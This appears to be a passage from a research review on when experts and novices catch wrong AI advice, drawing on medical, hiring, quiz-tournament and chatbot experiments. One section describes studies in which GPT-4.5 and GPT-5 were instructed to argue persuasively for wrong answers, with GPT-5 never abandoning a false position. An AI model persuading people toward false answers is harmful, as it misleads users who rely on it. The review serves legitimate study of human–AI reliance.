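In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 10 expert and 11 non-expert endoscopists to judge whether the lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos were adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists judged every video without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged it again with the AI's diagnosis. The AI was a real medical device. When it gave a clear answer, it matched the laboratory diagnosis of the tissue about 85% of the time.

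The researchers measured how the AI changed the odds of a correct diagnosis, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. An odds ratio above 1 means that the AI helped, and one below 1 means that it did harm.

| Change in the odds of a correct diagnosis | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| When the AI was wrong | 0.45 | 0.63 |
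| All lesions | 1.15 | 1.61 |

Experts gained slightly less than non-experts from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, so they were worse at telling the two apart. The evidence that wrong advice harmed experts more is the stronger of the two findings, though it comes from only 21 people. The evidence that correct advice helped them less is weaker, with widely overlapping margins of error.

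Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being prudent. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may leave a dangerous growth in place, so experts may have preferred to accept a false alarm. Consistent with this, they accepted more of the AI's wrong "adenoma" diagnoses than non-experts did. With the AI, experts improved only in sensitivity, the share of adenomas they identified, whereas non-experts also improved in specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly identified as harmless.

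If this explanation is right, the experts were leaning towards a diagnosis rather than towards the machine. Measures of reliance that weight all mistakes equally would then underrate experts for knowing which mistakes matter most. The researchers offered this explanation for a result they called counter-intuitive, so it needs its own test, for example with lesions where a false alarm is the more harmful error.

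The odds ratios also measure the change in accuracy, not the final accuracy. For example, if an expert is right about 60% of the lesions that the AI gets wrong and a non-expert about 50%, ratios of 0.45 and 0.63 would lower those figures to about 40% and 39%. The expert would lose much more accuracy but still be at least as accurate as the non-expert. The starting percentages are invented, but the experts in the study were more accurate overall.

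Comparing trust with self-confidence, as the factory research did, doesn't explain the result either. Experts were less confident than non-experts in both their own diagnoses and the AI's. Both groups were slightly more confident in the AI than in themselves, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in the size of this gap.

Both groups did consider how sure the AI seemed. Its label could change from one moment of the video to the next, and endoscopists took a steady label as a sign of confidence. They were right to do so, since the AI was correct in 91% of the cases where they judged its confidence to be very high and 67% of those where they judged it to be very low. Noticing that a label keeps changing takes no special knowledge of colonoscopy, so similar cues could also help people outside their field.

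Another endoscopy study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. Non-experts were more likely to use correct suggestions to fix their mistakes.

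### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Specialists can also be so reluctant to change their minds that they gain almost nothing from a good system. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. After each initial rating, the dermatologists saw advice from a simulated AI and could revise their answer. The researchers told them in advance that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

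When dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 10.04% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 14.4% of the time. Their average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from about 64%. They would have scored 79% if they had always followed the AI's advice.

Measured by how far they moved towards the advice, dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong. The two switching rates, however, give a d′ of about −0.2, which would mean they accepted wrong advice slightly more readily than right advice. The d′ is negative partly because answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. A small move could therefore make a right answer wrong, while correcting a wrong answer often took a larger move.

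More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less, but they were hardly more accurate. Without the AI, those with more than five years of experience got 64.10% of the lesions right, compared with 63.51% for the rest, and the AI helped both groups equally little.

### Counts from the 2026 review

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies published up to May 2025. Researchers had examined expertise more often than any other factor, usually by comparing clinicians with different levels of training or years of experience.

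| Outcome | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Performance | AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two |
| Attitudes | Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in four of five |
| Actions | Experts followed AI less often in five of ten, with no clear relationship in the other five |

These counts are approximate. The performance results add up to 17 studies, but the article's discussion gives a total of 16. An earlier version from 2025, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reported four studies in which experts followed AI less and seven with no clear relationship. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, a rule that excludes both the endoscopists in Reverberi's experiment and the radiologists in Dratsch's.

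Jackson and colleagues explain the performance results by comparing the clinician's skill with the AI's. Experts accept less advice, so they lose little if they are already as good as the AI, and they are protected when it is wrong. Non-experts have more to gain from the advice, so it makes sense for them to accept more of it. On this account, clinicians as a group trust the AI roughly the right amount, even though individuals often can't tell which recommendations to trust.

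The dermatologists do not fit this account well. The more experienced ones relied less on the AI although they were no better without it, and both groups would have gained from following it more. Senior clinicians' lower trust is well calibrated only if they are also more accurate at the task.

The even split on actions may come partly from how researchers measure them. Jackson and colleagues found that the most common measure was simple agreement with the AI, followed by switching from a first answer. The two can give conflicting impressions. For example, an AI might be right on 80% of two-option questions, an expert on 90% and a non-expert on 60%, with independent errors. Even if both people ignored the AI, the expert would agree with it 74% of the time and the non-expert only 56%, because the expert and the AI are so often both right. If the expert instead yielded in 15% of disagreements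 and the non-expert in 50%, both would end up agreeing with the AI about 78% of the time, even though the non-expert switched far more often.

| | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI before seeing its advice | 74% | 56% |
| Yields when they disagree | 15% | 50% |
| Agrees with the AI afterwards | 78% | 78% |

A researcher who measured agreement would report no relationship with expertise, while one who measured switching would report that non-experts switched more than three times as often. Combining results for right and wrong advice can also hide a difference. Radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment accepted more right advice and less wrong advice than other physicians, which partly cancels out in a total. Only two of the 45 studies specifically measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

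The review's findings also come from a narrow range of situations. Thirty-six studies concerned diagnosis, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language models. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI.

### Recruiters and students

Outside medicine, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran the same personnel-selection experiment with 370 students and 242 human-resources employees. Participants checked 16 CVs against a list of criteria, with up to 45 seconds per CV, and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Some received no advice, while others received advice, supposedly from a colleague or an AI system, that was correct for three-quarters of the CVs.

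| | Students | Human-resources employees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Correct with right advice | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 57.6% | 55.9% |

The employees were no better than the students at resisting wrong advice, but they were also no better at the task itself, so they were experts only by job title. They had worked in human resources for an average of only 3.13 years, about half of the students also had some experience, and everyone had the criteria in front of them. The result therefore doesn't show that real expertise fails to help people resist wrong advice.

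In three further experiments with students, Cecil and colleagues tried to make wrong AI advice easier to spot. They coloured the words that had supposedly influenced the AI, removed the time limit, and then replaced the colours with a bar for each criterion. None of these changes made participants significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. With the bars, participants who received wrong advice became more confident in their decisions.

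### Different people on one task

All these experiments compare different people on one task, while the lawyer's case concerns one person in two fields. People in different occupations also differ in ways other than their knowledge of the subject. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, radiologists reported knowing more about AI than the other physicians did, and people who reported more knowledge of AI also made more correct diagnoses. Some of the gap between specialists and non-specialists may come from differences in knowledge of AI.

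Even the non-specialists had clinical knowledge relevant to the decision, because Jackson and colleagues excluded studies whose participants lacked it. An emergency physician who reads X-rays every week can recognise some bad advice about them, whereas the lawyer has never studied pharmacology. She might do worse than these non-specialists, or she might be more careful because she knows the subject is outside her field.

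Above all, the researchers did not test the same physicians in a second field. The internal and emergency physicians accepted 62% of the wrong advice about chest X-rays, but they might accept just as much wrong advice about treating an asthma attack, which is part of their own work. If so, their results would reflect a general tendency to agree with advice rather than their lack of specialization in radiology. The researchers also did not ask the radiologists, who did better on X-rays, to judge advice about asthma.

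## Experiments on who notices a chatbot's errors

Most of the aids in the medical experiments gave a diagnosis for one kind of image. A chatbot writes its wrong answers in the same fluent prose as its right ones and usually gives reasons for them, so its mistakes may be harder to notice.

Suppose a student learns statistics from a chatbot that sometimes explains a method wrongly. Her scores on practice questions would show how much the errors hurt her learning, but not whether she noticed them.

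Knowing the law could protect the lawyer from a chatbot's legal error in two ways. She may notice the error, or she may answer correctly from memory without noticing it, perhaps because she only skimmed the reply. So if experts' scores fall less than novices' when a chatbot makes mistakes, that alone doesn't show that experts notice more of them. Researchers need to record what people notice as well as what they answer, because a legal mistake can make the lawyer more careful about the chatbot's drug advice only if she notices it.

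### Checking only what looks wrong

Many people check a chatbot's reply only when it conflicts with what they already believe. This saves an expert a lot of work, but it is a poor strategy for a novice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. An expert and a novice each check every answer that contradicts their own belief and accept the rest, and a check always reveals the truth. When the chatbot and the novice are both wrong about something, the chatbot's answer matches the novice's belief half the time.

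| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows the right answer | 80% | 20% |
| Has no opinion | 20% | 50% |
| Believes something false | 0% | 30% |
| Answers checked | 16 | 31 |
| Errors found | 16 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 13 |
| Errors found by checking the same number at random | 3 | 6 |

The novice checks almost twice as many answers as the expert but finds fewer than half as many errors. She would find nearly as many by choosing which answers to check at random. Of her 31 checks, 24 are of correct answers that contradict her false beliefs. She misses 13 errors, ten on matters she had no opinion about and three that match her own mistaken beliefs.

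A novice does better to check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, as the lawyer does when she calls a pharmacist about the blood thinner.

### Quiz players with AI teammates

Experts can also be misled by an answer that agrees with their own mistake. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams with the help of AI systems. Other people had built these systems from models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

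The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have scored 77.6%, so the teams must have answered some questions correctly when both AIs were wrong.

The paper's two main error rates describe teams, not individual players:

- Teams missed an opportunity in 3.9% of cases. These are cases where the first answer was wrong, the right one appeared in at least one AI's answer or explanation, and the team did not change its answer.
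- Teams were misled in 1.7% of cases, meaning that they gave up a right first answer after seeing the AIs' suggestions.

Both rates look very low, but they depend heavily on whether either AI agreed with the team's first answer.

| First answer | Did either AI agree with it? | Cases | What the team did wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the right answer available | Yes | 31 | Kept it | 64.5% |
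| Wrong, with the right answer available | No | 967 | Kept it | 2.0% |
| Right | Yes | 604 | Gave it up | 0.5% |
| Right | No | 62 | Gave it up | 12.9% |

The AIs seldom misled teams, largely because at least one of the two usually agreed with a team's right answer. When neither did, teams gave up a right answer about one time in eight. About half of the missed opportunities came from just 31 cases in which one AI made the same mistake as the team while the other gave the right answer.

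Teams missed few opportunities because they were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 cases, so they had little reason to keep it. The cases in which a team was confident and neither AI agreed with it are a fairer test of judgement. In those cases, teams changed 91.7% of their wrong answers and 8.9% of their right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. The average rates in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed gave a d′ of only about 0.4.

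Knowledge was probably one reason for this. An experienced quiz player on the research team watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose their answers. Teams were right just over 90% of the time when they relied on what they knew about the subject, but only slightly more than half the time when they relied on an AI's confidence score. Unlike a lawyer who asks one chatbot about ibuprofen, though, players could also discuss each answer with teammates and see whether the two AIs agreed, which is a useful clue even for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

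All these rates are approximate. The cases in the table add up to 1,664, although the paper reports collecting only 1,440 such decisions. Its formula for being misled also requires at least one AI to be wrong, but its counts appear to include cases where both were right.

It is unclear whether the best players were also the best at using AI. Gor and colleagues report a calibration "gap" of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players. This seems to favour the better players, but the paper does not define the gap. They also report that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams of middling skill were best at balancing trust and doubt, while one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Both results are uncertain because there were only nine teams. Every player was experienced, so the tournaments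 can't show how novices would have done.

In another part of the game, an AI could answer on its team's behalf before the players had seen its answer, and the team could mute it to prevent this. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when asked about an artwork, though the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Teams muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of their decisions to mute came later than would have been best.

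Teams also got better at choosing between their two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams' rate of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% as the tournaments went on. The players could see how the AIs were performing, but ordinary chatbot users often can't.

### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what happens when people don't find out whether a chatbot was right. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each choice. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

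The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one or, in some experiments, argued for each half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

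| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. Those who didn't learn the answers relied on it about as much as on one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.

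The first two rows come from separate experiments, so their participants may have differed in other ways. The last two rows come from a single experiment in which the researchers assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. Even with feedback, 61% of participants followed the unreliable assistant on a question they were unsure about. Some would have switched anyway, and the researchers expected about 40% to do so by chance.

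Participants without feedback had noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment's first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the fifth question they were just as willing to follow the always-wrong assistant as the always-right one.

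This resembles Gell-Mann amnesia within a single short session, though the participants may not have forgotten anything. Jones and colleagues suggest that the participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A participant who disagreed with the assistant about physics might have thought that either of them could be wrong.

A real expert can often settle such a disagreement. If the lawyer doubts what a chatbot tells her about a contract, she can read the relevant case and find out whether it was right, so she may learn more about a chatbot's reliability than these participants did. When she asks about medicines, she is closer to the participants who never learned the correct answers. The experiments do not show whether confirming a chatbot's errors in law would change how she treats its medical answers, because all five conversations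 drew on the same mix of questions.

Participants also trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50% of the time if it was another person. Nobody told them which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. They adopted GPT-5's next answer 90% of the time after it had given four right answers, compared with 55% when only two of the four had been right.

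Most participants were students, and the researchers did not pay anyone for correct answers or let anyone look things up. People with more at stake might have been harder to persuade. The researchers also instructed the assistants to persuade, and a chatbot that makes a mistake without that instruction may defend it less skilfully.

### Prior confidence

Confidence in their first answer helped participants resist the assistant, particularly when that answer was right. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which participants could not tell from the assistant's past record whether it was right this time, and estimated how often participants at different levels of confidence would give in when the assistant disagreed with them. The last two columns show discrimination and response criterion, calculated from those estimates.

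| Confidence in first answer | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.49 | −0.50 |

At 50% confidence, people followed right and wrong arguments almost equally often. At 90% confidence, they followed both less often, and wrong ones much less often, so they were more sceptical and somewhat better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. They were still poor at telling them apart, and they gave up a right answer 60% of the time.

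Confidence probably helps because a person who is sure of a right answer often knows why it is right and can test the assistant's argument against that reason. The third experiment supports this explanation. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer without an argument. They resisted wrong hints no more than right ones, even on questions they felt sure about.

But participants' confidence was a very poor guide to what they knew in these experiments. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. An expert's confidence in her own field should be more reliable, so it may help her more than it helped these participants. Outside her field, though, she could feel just as sure of a popular misconception.

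Knowledge seems to have helped people mainly before the conversation started. Participants who rated their own expertise higher gave more right answers at first, but they were no harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted more. An increase of one standard deviation in this trait lowered the assistant's success by 3.9 percentage points. Unlike knowledge of contract law, this trait is not tied to one subject. However, the figure combines right and wrong arguments, so it does not show that these people were better at telling them apart.

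### Familiar topics

Even on a familiar topic, people may be more inclined to believe a wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions on finance, geography, law and biology. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

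After each question, participants rated their familiarity with its topic. The researchers measured knowledge of chatbots separately, by asking participants how well they understood seven terms related to AI, and called this chatbot literacy.

The next table converts the study's estimates into odds. A figure above 1 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer.

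| One standard deviation higher | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was right | Odds of agreeing when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic | × 1.42 | × 1.52 |
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.72 | × 2.03 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |
| Chatbot literacy | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more, by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they were readier to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pattern for trust was similar. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its right answers along with its wrong ones.

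Chatbot literacy had a more useful effect. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on literacy had 1.51 times the odds of choosing the right answer, and the researchers found no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. Higher literacy did not clearly reduce agreement with wrong answers either. The questions had four options, so more literate users may have picked the right one more often after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

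These results do not show that expertise makes people gullible, because participants rated their own familiarity, and only after reading the chatbot's answer and any other pages they had opened. A fluent explanation could have made them both more likely to agree and more likely to call the topic familiar, whatever they actually knew. The questions were also likely to mislead people with a little knowledge. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a particular tiger, the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who knows that mosquitoes kill huge numbers of people might accept this and overlook the word "single".

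Familiarity also had no clear effect on whether people checked. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these websites. But visiting them was not clearly associated with better answers, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. Someone without training in a subject may find the right page and still not know which source to believe.

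### Rarer and more plausible errors

Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions, taken from a public collection, that two chatbots had answered badly. They dropped most of these because newer models could answer them correctly. Instead, they wrote questions for which many sources offer an answer that meets only some of the question's conditions. If errors increasingly come from such questions, people will need to read closely to catch them, and a quick search may turn up the same wrong answer.

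The switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggests that a newer model can defend a false answer more consistently. In one question, GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. It abandoned the false answer in 54% of those conversations, and the researchers removed the question before the fourth experiment. On the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 abandoned 4.6% of its false positions, while GPT-5 abandoned none in 702 conversations about right and wrong answers. Participants talking to GPT-5 therefore had one less clue that something was wrong.

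GPT-5 also made mistakes when it was arguing for the right answer, usually by getting a detail wrong in an otherwise correct argument. For example, to explain how smooth the Earth would be if it shrank to the size of a billiard ball, it repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest as about 0.15 mm, when the true figure is about 0.04 mm. A reader who agrees with the conclusion has little reason to recalculate the number, even if she knows how.

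People who can't check the content may judge an answer by how it looks. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. In the quiz tournaments, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or wording similar to the question's, though neither feature was a good sign that the answer was right. In Yazan and colleagues' study, a version of the chatbot with emojis and a friendlier tone roughly doubled participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

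Users could still miss fewer errors with a newer model because it makes fewer, even though they are harder to spot. The figures below are invented and assume that both experts and non-experts notice a smaller share of the newer model's errors.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Share of errors an expert notices | 80% | 40% |
| Errors an expert misses | 40 | 30 |
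| Share of errors a non-expert notices | 15% | 10% |
| Errors a non-expert misses | 170 | 45 |

Both people end up with fewer mistakes with the newer model, but the non-expert gains far more. Expertise prevents 130 errors with the older model and only 15 with the newer one. The expert notices only 20 errors in 1,000 answers from the newer model, so it looks 98% accurate to her when it is 95% accurate. If she takes that impression into another field, she will start out trusting the model more than its accuracy even in her own field justifies.

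Whether experts' detection rates have fallen this far still has to be tested. The experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are all older than today's leading models, and the researchers either selected the wrong answers or told the model to argue for them. A better test would be a crossover experiment in which specialists from two fields try to spot mistakes that a current model made without being told to.

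## Self-rated expertise and confidence beyond one's knowledge

A lawyer who overrates her knowledge of medicine could misuse a chatbot's drug advice in two opposite ways. First, she might prefer her own answer to the chatbot's. In the earlier example, she put her chance of being right about drugs at 30% and the chatbot's at 80%, so she relied on the chatbot. If her success in law led her to put her own chance at 85%, she would rely on herself and be right 30% of the time instead of 80%.

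She might also accept the chatbot's answers but overrate her ability to check them. Suppose again that 20 of its 100 drug answers are wrong and she notices three. If she believed she caught 80% of errors, she would conclude that the chatbot had made about four and that she had missed only one. In fact she would have missed 17, but she would see little reason to call a pharmacist.

Overconfidence can therefore cause under-reliance or over-reliance, depending on whether she overrates her own answers or her ability to judge someone else's.

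### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Psychologists measure overclaiming by asking people how well they know each term on a list that includes some made-up ones. Suppose the lawyer sees "estoppel", "consideration" and "the rule of lateral tender". The first two are real legal terms, but the third is invented, so she is overclaiming if she says she knows it.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another study, the researchers warned participants that some of the concepts were fictitious. The link remained as strong, which suggests that people were not simply trying to look knowledgeable.

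A further study, described in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. Participants took either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. The easy quiz raised people's opinion of their own expertise, and they then claimed to be familiar with places that do not exist. They probably did not know more geography than the others, so seeing themselves as more expert probably caused the overclaiming.

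In the study most relevant to the lawyer, Atir and colleagues compared different subjects and found that people who thought they knew a lot about one, such as biology, overclaimed knowledge specifically in that subject. By analogy, a lawyer who thinks highly of her legal knowledge would claim to know invented legal terms, but not invented drugs. This is evidence against the idea that self-rated expertise spreads by itself to other subjects, although the finding is correlational and the participants were not necessarily professionals in those subjects.

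The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, concluded that experts can struggle to recognise when they have reached the limits of their knowledge. The comparison between subjects suggests that this is a particular risk near the edges of their own field, where unfamiliar terms resemble things they know.

Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and a lawyer who believes she knows the case law might feel that she has heard of an invented case and not think she needs to look it up. Self-rated expertise would then cause over-reliance in her own field. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, Atir says that judging one's own knowledge may be especially hard for people who already believe they know a lot. Her experiments did not involve advice, so the effect on reliance is a guess.

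### Experts who overrate their own understanding

People with formal training also misjudge what they know. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, write full explanations, and then rate themselves again. A lower second rating meant that they had overestimated how well they could explain the topic. People with more education judged themselves accurately on familiar everyday topics but overestimated themselves on topics from their college major. Fisher and Keil attributed this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten since studying the subject.

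A lawyer who last studied property law twenty years ago might therefore think she can still check a chatbot's explanation of it when she can't. That would be overconfidence within her own field, however. The educated participants' accuracy on everyday topics suggests that formal training does not make people overconfident about everything.

### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, discusses experts who carry their confidence into other fields. He calls an expert a trespasser when she passes judgement on a question in a field where she lacks the evidence or the skills to answer it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because many questions require knowledge from more than one field,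 and that experts should usually be more modest about such questions.

He allows that a trespasser may be justified if the other field has no relevant evidence or skills to offer, or if her own skills transfer to it. But she needs good reasons to believe that one of these conditions holds, and someone who has never learned the other field is badly placed to judge what she is missing.

On this account, the lawyer trespasses if she declares a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen medically sound because she is good at evaluating legal arguments, but not if she only asks the question. Some of her skills may transfer, and she might notice that the reply contradicts itself, but she still wouldn't know whether the two drugs interact.

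Ballantyne's argument is about what experts are entitled to believe, so it does not depend on how often they overstep their expertise. Famous cases could not show how often this happens, because they leave out experts who stay quiet about other fields, such as a chemist who does not comment on medicine.

### Self-rated experts and sound advice

The finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues shows how self-rated expertise can affect reliance on AI. They averaged three self-ratings of financial skill on a five-point scale and classed the 115 people who scored at least 3.667 as experts. Some of these people probably had real experience, because the researchers deliberately recruited 100 people with active trading accounts who made or shared their household's financial decisions.

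The averages for the first two decisions show how far the self-rated experts' confidence exceeded any advantage in knowledge. At this stage, everyone received advice on both. The figures for the other participants are calculated from the averages for the self-rated experts and the whole sample.

| First two decisions | Self-rated experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a good option at first | 79% | 74% |
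| Confidence in that choice (0–100) | 75 | 56 |
| Confidence in the AI's recommendation (0–100) | 84 | 76 |
| Chose a good option after advice | 88% | 93% |

Self-rated experts were much more confident than the others but only slightly more accurate. After seeing advice that was always sound, they were slightly less accurate. These differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since each person made only two decisions.

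The self-rated experts also had more confidence in the AI's recommendations, so distrust does not explain why they followed them less. Comparing trust with self-confidence, as in the factory research, explains it better. Both groups trusted the AI more than themselves, but the gap was only about half as large among the self-rated experts. The AI confirmed their choice whenever they had picked a good option, which may account for part of their confidence in it.

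*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a similar result from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Among 249 participants, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. This is stronger evidence about misplaced confidence because these participants overestimated themselves, rather than simply thinking well of themselves.

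### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether self-rated experts would accept more advice from an AI that gave advice less often. For about half of the participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth. According to the instructions, the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. The AI always gave advice to the other participants. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and no participant learned whether any answer was correct.

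| Accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups responded differently, and the difference was statistically significant. The small fall among the other participants could be due to chance.

Declining sometimes seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the AI's advice, rather than winning them over. When they had started with a poor option, they accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first declined (60.6%) and before the equivalent point with the AI that always advised (56.7%). After that, acceptance fell to 41.4% with the AI that always advised, but was 67.2% with the one that sometimes declined. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

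Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people with firm opinions find it tiring to compare each recommendation with their own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), while the other participants reported 2.8 in both conditions. But the researchers estimate that the reduction in effort raised the self-rated experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect how they felt about the advice.

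The researchers also tested whether actual skill could account for the result. They replaced the self-ratings with the share of good first choices each person had made, and found that this did not predict how people responded to an AI that sometimes declined. They concluded that what matters here is people's belief in their competence rather than their actual competence. This is plausible, but their measure of skill was rough because it was based on at most six decisions per person.

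Accepting more advice helped people in this experiment because all the advice was sound. If some had been wrong, the self-rated experts' reluctance might have protected them, and an AI that made them more receptive might have harmed them. A real chatbot could reduce this risk by declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong. A lawyer would then have a good reason to trust the answers it did give about drugs. In the experiment, the researchers placed the refusals at random, so the refusals gave no indication of whether the other answers were reliable.

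### Familiarity and changing one's mind

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics Requiring Expertise*, measured both formal training and self-rated familiarity. They recruited 30 university students, half from chemical or environmental engineering. Each student gave an opinion on eight topics. Four involved chemistry, such as the persistent pollutants known as PFAS, and four did not, such as whether to ban TikTok. The students rated their familiarity with each topic, read five short texts about it and could then change their opinion. AI wrote some of the texts and people wrote the others.

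Students who felt more familiar with a topic were less likely to change their minds. Each one-unit increase in familiarity lowered the odds of a change by about 39%. In the interviews, most said they were harder to persuade if they had already heard of an issue and formed a view.

This looks like the opposite of what Yazan and colleagues found, but their participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the chatbot's answer. Li's participants rated theirs before reading the texts, and had already committed to an opinion.

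The effect of actual knowledge is less clear. Li and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds less on the chemistry topics, but the type of topic is not among the significant predictors in their statistical model. They also inferred students' knowledge from their degrees rather than testing it. In interviews, chemistry students said their training helped them check facts quickly and made them harder to mislead. Students without this training found the topics difficult, and some made up their minds without fully understanding them.

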